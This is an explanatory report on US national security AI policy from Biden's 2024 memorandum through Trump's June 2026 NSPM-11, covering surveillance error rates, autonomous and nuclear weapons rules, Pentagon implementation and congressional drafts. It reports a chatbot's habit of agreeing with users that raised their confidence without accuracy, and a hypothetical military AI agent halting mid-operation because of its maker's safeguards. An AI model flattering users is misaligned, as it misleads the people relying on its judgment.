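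Testing would show the false positives that worried Tucker. Suppose the agency runs the model on a million people, of whom 100 are real threats. If the model catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, the list contains 90 threats and 9,999 innocent people, so over 99% of those listed are innocent. The framework sets no maximum error rate. It bars the agency from using the model if the benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, but it leaves that judgment to the agency. The agency could reasonably decide that a list of 10,000 names is a useful starting point for analysts if they check each one. The safeguards against automation bias are therefore especially important here, because a tired analyst who approves every name the model flags would put thousands of innocent people under surveillance.

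In an emergency, the chief AI officer could waive the realistic testing after determining in writing that the testing would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer would have to consult privacy or other relevant officials, and report the waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The public would learn only the total number of waivers and whatever the privacy officials could disclose in their annual reports.

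The people on the list would probably never know. If the agency used AI to deny one of its own employees access to classified information, it would generally have to tell the employee, but it has no such duty to people outside the government. Oversight officials should consider setting up a complaints procedure, but people who do not know about the surveillance cannot complain. Neither the memorandum nor the framework gives anyone a right they could enforce in court.

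### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Tucker's article mentions neither nuclear nor autonomous weapons. He wrote it before the White House published the full text, but that does not entirely explain the omission, because officials discussed both on the call he attended. Klepper's *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise* (2024), an Associated Press report from the same morning, included the nuclear ban.

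The ban covers actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons, so it extends beyond the launch to the advice and warnings that a president relies on. AI may still help with those tasks as long as a human stays involved. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* described this as a reaffirmation of longstanding policy. It was still significant because the administration had dropped a similar commitment from the Political Declaration a year earlier. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that American officials probably raised the subject with China in Geneva in May 2024.

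The framework has a single sentence on autonomous weapons, which leaves them to Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies". The loitering munition described earlier would therefore go through the Pentagon's senior review as before. Because the sentence covers successor policies, the Pentagon could also loosen or tighten the rules by revising its own directive, without a change to the framework. Another sentence requires military uses of AI to follow the Political Declaration, turning a voluntary international pledge into an instruction to American agencies.

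Software that recommends targets to a human is harder to classify under the framework. Katrina Manson, another reporter on the call, noted that American forces were already using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, to support strikes in the Middle East, and asked how the policy dealt with the dangers. The officials referred her to the framework, the declaration and the directive. The framework's list of high-impact activities does not name target selection, but the general definition should include it, because a decision to strike creates risks to safety. The casualty-estimate rule also applies. Target recommendation was the use that most concerned Khlaaf and colleagues, and the framework could have addressed it explicitly.

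### Reactions

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the policy let national security agencies "police themselves". According to *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (Miller, 2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, made the same complaint. In a set of expert responses published by Just Security, Patrick Toomey of the ACLU pointed out that neither document mentions the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. He also thought agencies would easily get around the ban on targeting people "solely" for their speech by citing another reason, as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had done with similar rules.

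Others in the same collection shared the concern. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that Homeland Security's internal oversight offices had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, praised much of the memorandum but noted that it did not require agencies to report to Congress. She had wanted several agencies to review high-impact uses together, so that none decided alone.

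Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science adviser, was more favourable, saying that the documents protect people more than the law required. Horowitz, who had recently left the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum balanced clear limits with rapid adoption, and that agencies had decades of experience in using AI safely. Both points are fair, but neither answers Toomey's objection that nobody outside the executive branch could check whether agencies followed the rules, and the text supports him.

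Some critics worried instead that Biden's AI policies were too restrictive. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in the Just Security collection that China would not respect American limits and that the lists of restricted uses might hold back valuable applications. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center found the memorandum itself fairly comprehensive but feared that the administration's wider AI policies would slow businesses' adoption of the technology, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US defense industry harness AI power while mitigating risks?* (2024).

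The administration argued that rules would speed up adoption. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that day that "uncertainty breeds caution", and compared the framework to the safety standards that let early trains run faster. CSIS plausibly argues that officials who do not know what the rules allow avoid new tools for fear of damaging their careers. A list of permitted and forbidden uses removes some of that fear, but the required paperwork discourages adoption. Neither Sullivan nor CSIS offered evidence on which effect is larger.

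It was also unclear whether agencies had the people to do all this. In Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, compared the work to assembling a plane in mid-flight. Agencies would have to hire experts quickly and get them security clearances while private companies competed for the same people. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks for the AI Safety Institute within a year and wrote that the institute "lacks significant funding and staff".

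John Miller of ITI, a trade group for large technology companies, thought the deadline for testing two models was realistic because the institute was already working with developers. But he wondered how it would fit with the guidance on testing, which was due at the same time. Horowitz told Roll Call that the deadlines reflected months of discussion among the agencies. That suggests the agencies had agreed to the work, though it does not show they had the staff for it.

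Tucker ended his article by noting that politics might disrupt the framework, because Trump had vowed to repeal Biden's AI order. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expected a Trump administration to "pull the plug" on the memorandum as well, since it stemmed from that order. Others told Roll Call that support for military AI was too strong in both parties for a partisan dispute to stop its adoption. Trump won the election on 5 November. When he took office on 20 January 2025, agencies still had three months before they had to apply the minimum safeguards.

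## How the Pentagon said it would apply the rules, and what replaced them

When Biden issued his memorandum, the Pentagon already had a strategy, a toolkit and a small staff for putting its AI ethics principles into practice. Officials said in October 2024 that they would use these to help carry out the memorandum. Over the next year and a half, the work fell behind schedule. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined responsible AI in January 2026, and President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June.

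### The plans up to 2024

The responsible AI strategy of June 2022 divided the work into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort". The CDAO would write guidance and policy for the whole department, while the military services and other components would find the staff and do most of the work, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use software they do not trust.

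In November 2023 the CDAO issued a Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, which according to GAO superseded the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. The new strategy supported responsible AI mainly through better data. Each component was to carry it out at a pace that depended partly on how advanced the component judged itself to be.

The toolkit was for people who build and buy AI. In Brandi Vincent's DefenseScoop article *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House’s new rules* (2024), John Turner, then the CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, said developers could already find plenty of tools for detecting bias or assessing a dataset, but combining them was difficult. The toolkit's interactive guidance linked each ethics principle to specific technical resources over the life of a system.

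Suppose a programme manager wants software that watches an army depot's cameras for intruders. On Turner's description, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The manager starts from the ethics principles and the stage the project has reached.
2. The toolkit points to technical resources for that stage. For the "equitable" principle, one might be a test of whether the software flags some groups of people more often than others.
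3. The developers run the tests, fix what they can and keep the results.
4. The manager returns to the toolkit as the project moves from design to testing and then into use.
5. The manager takes the collected results to the official who approves the system, as evidence that it is responsible.

This gives the official concrete evidence to inspect. Turner did not mention a minimum score, so the official would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

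Vincent interviewed Turner at a forum on responsible AI on 29 October 2024, five days after Biden issued the memorandum. That morning Turner had co-led the Pentagon's first meeting on carrying it out. He counted 66 actions in the memorandum, the framework and a classified annex. Matthew Johnson, whose team made the toolkit, was also helping to lead a group defining minimum risk practices for the whole federal government.

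Turner confirmed that the Pentagon would revisit Directive 3000.09 to make sure it complied with the new rules. In a statement a week later, he suggested this would take little work, writing that the existing approval processes were "well positioned to incorporate" the memorandum's safeguards.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks addressed the same forum remotely. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* (2024), she said the Pentagon had got ahead in implementing Biden's 2023 order and that its AI was "more resilient and effective than ever" as a result. The department's account gives no figures to support this. Hicks also said other agencies, allies and leading technology companies were using the Pentagon's toolkits and guidelines. She wanted AI adopted both quickly and safely, and said "we don't have the luxury of choosing" between the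 two.

### What the Pentagon carried out

The Pentagon took some of the promised steps. The CDAO completed an implementation plan for the 2023 strategy, and the DoD Office of Inspector General closed a recommendation after seeing the documents. DoD components also appointed people to lead their work on responsible AI. CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first of the 64 tasks to be finished.

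Progress on the rest was slow. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings, reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon had therefore finished about 55%, against a target of 76% for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It had not reached its 56% target for the previous fiscal year either, so the delay began before Biden left office. The CDAO also counted finished tasks without measuring whether the Pentagon's AI had become more trustworthy.

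The council through which components coordinate this work stopped meeting in late 2024, just as the Pentagon was starting on Biden's memorandum. It did not meet again until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), another summary of the GAO report. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

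The CDAO's responsible AI division was also short of staff. Turner had said that the memorandum brought more attention and resources from senior leaders, but Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

It is unclear how many of the 66 actions the Pentagon completed. Turner promised to revisit Directive 3000.09, but the 2023 text was still in force when Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

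### Tucker on the January 2026 strategy

Tucker covered Hegseth's six-page strategy in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy uses the name Department of War, which has been a secondary name for the Pentagon since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

He found a good deal of continuity. Like the 2023 strategy, the new one emphasised rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, but its plans were much more specific. One of its seven main projects, Swarm Forge, would test new ways of using AI in combat. Another would use AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Hegseth also announced that staff would have access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified networks.

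Tucker wrote that any mention of the ethical use of AI was gone. A section on responsible AI carried the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful.

GAO's account of the strategy supports Tucker's main point. In 2022, "responsible AI" described the care the Pentagon would take with AI. By 2026, Hegseth's definition also included using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. But Tucker went too far when he listed responsible AI and ethics among the "blockers" to data sharing that the strategy would remove. The passage he quoted as evidence is about which models the Pentagon may use, not about data.

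Hegseth also gave the under secretary for research and engineering 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tucker took this to mean that AI would have to meet only the ordinary legal standard for the use of force, and no longer a "special higher standard" of "meaningful human control". He added that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the "long-stated preference" for such control, which could confuse commanders.

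Tucker credited the Pentagon with a standard, "meaningful human control", that its officials had deliberately avoided. The standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Horowitz, explaining it in 2025, rejected "meaningful human control" as too strict. Campaigners for a treaty use the stricter phrase, and so does British defence doctrine, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

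Tucker also read too much into the contract language. An "any lawful use" clause stops a supplier from forbidding a lawful use, but it does not release officers from the Pentagon's own rules, including the senior review of autonomous weapons. He was right to expect confusion, though, since the directive does not define "appropriate" and commanders could disagree over that word as much as over "meaningful".

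### Whether the ethics principles still applied

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered part of Tucker's criticism in February 2026 at an Amazon Web Services event for investors in Florida. He said the 2020 ethics principles were still in place, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). He said the good and bad thing about a hierarchy is that when the secretary approves a set of policies, "people follow them. So that's not an issue."

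GAO's evidence suggests that Pentagon components did not always apply the department's signed policy on responsible AI. Auditors asked ten components about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible AI tenets, the six priorities that guide how it applies its AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so a sample of ten doesn't show how common the problem is.

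Michael was more concerned about suppliers. The Pentagon had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025 "without a lot of specificity", and now wanted all four to allow every lawful use. Only Anthropic was still refusing. Sources inside the company had told Reuters that the Pentagon was pushing to use Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons targeting. Michael described an "extremely dangerous" situation in which a military AI agent suddenly stopped working because of the company's built-in safeguards. Within weeks, the Pentagon declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk.

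Tucker argued in March that this dispute was distracting people from a more serious danger. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), he warned that commercial AI tools might make military staff worse at telling fact from fiction. He drew on three recent studies:

- A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory found that language models can make their users' thinking more uniform. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write it, told Tucker that this could discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that uncover rare exceptions.
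- Researchers at Wharton found that people using language models check the results less and less, and rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong. They called this "cognitive surrender".
- A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

As Tucker describes them, none of these studies tested military staff choosing targets, so their application to war is his inference, which he supported with interviews. A former senior military official told him that demand for new targets rises as a conflict goes on, and that the military might have deployed the tools too quickly to set up checks on their effects. An Anthropic official said that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Both sources were anonymous, but the Anthropic official's statement is more credible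 because the official was conceding a weakness in the company's own product.

Tucker's argument exposes a weakness in Directive 3000.09, whose standard of human judgment protects civilians only if the humans judge well. An officer who approves whatever list the software produces is hardly exercising independent judgment. Tucker did not mention that Biden's framework, which was formally still in force that March, required safeguards against automation bias.

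### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed a new national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. Both presidents wanted agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, but their rules differ considerably:

| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
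|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine specific restrictions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Safeguards | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | A new governance policy, due by 3 September 2026 |
| Accountability | Chief AI officers and governance boards in each agency | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep a human in critical steps | No provision |
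| AI companies | Voluntary testing of new models | No company may be able to disable, or secretly alter, AI that the military depends on |

NSPM-11 states that commanders and agency heads "remain" accountable, so they already had this responsibility. But it drops the requirement that each agency have a specialist official to check on AI. The new governance policy could bring that role back, because Trump asked for it to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate.

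The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, describes the memorandum's clause on ending contracts as a requirement, while other accounts treat it as optional. Termination is mandatory once a company meets the memorandum's test. Agency heads "shall" direct the termination of contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They "may" also set up a process for granting exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them.

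In Michael's example, an AI agent stops in the middle of an operation because of a safeguard its maker built in. One such failure would probably not count as a repeated pattern. If the company kept the safeguard and the agent kept stopping, the agency head could decide that there was a pattern. The agency head would then have to end the contract, and the company would also lose its work as a subcontractor. If the military still needed the agent, the agency head could grant a waiver and report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, so agency heads have considerable discretion before they must end a contract.

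It is less clear what happens to a company that openly refuses, during negotiations, to sell AI for a certain purpose. Agencies must make sure that no company can "prevent use of" a system that troops depend on, but troops do not yet depend on a system that is still being negotiated. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connected the terms for companies to the dispute with Anthropic. That dispute involved both situations, because the military was already using Anthropic's models and the company would not agree to new terms.

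### Arguments for and against the change

The Trump administration argued that the old rules slowed the military down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum "outdated" and objected to its "ideological mandates". In his text, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dependence on single suppliers. There is little evidence for the complaint about bureaucracy. Biden's framework did require a lot of paperwork, but the components that described problems to GAO wanted more coordination on responsible AI.

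A better argument, about who should decide, justifies limiting what suppliers can do but not dropping the government's own list of prohibited uses. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove a commander, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. A supplier that can switch off a system during a battle also has power over people's lives without being in the chain of command.

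The privacy group EPIC makes a similar objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, arguing that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little information on how to protect them. A comparison with Biden's framework supports this criticism. Under that framework, an agency had to test for errors and weigh the risks before it started ranking people for surveillance. NSPM-11 requires the agency to obey the law and leaves the details to a later policy.

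The contract clause could also work against Trump's aim of having agencies buy from many suppliers. Michael said of the four big AI companies, "We want all four of them." Cutting off a company that objects to certain uses leaves the military more dependent on the others.

### The directive and the defence bill in late 2026

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policies. Trump did not tell Hegseth whether to keep or remove the human judgment standard and the senior review. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

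Outside experts disagreed about how much to change the directive. Tan wanted to update its definitions without overhauling them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a broader change, in which the Pentagon would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring targeting software under the directive even when a separate, conventional weapon carries out the strike. It would also address Tucker's worry more directly than another rule about drones, because a tired officer is most likely to defer to a machine when using this software.

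The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in October that each military service would set up its own part of a planned command.

Congress may put some of the directive into law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence authorisation bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its draft six days later. That draft would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review of autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

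The draft also partly explains what the phrase means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. The ban would restore part of what Trump rescinded.

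These rules would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own, or a memorandum, which the next president can rescind. Enforcing them would take money, but the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The authorisation bill could still be changed on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong rules on AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a separate spending bill, refers to the authorisation act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. It is unclear whether Congress has passed the act since October.
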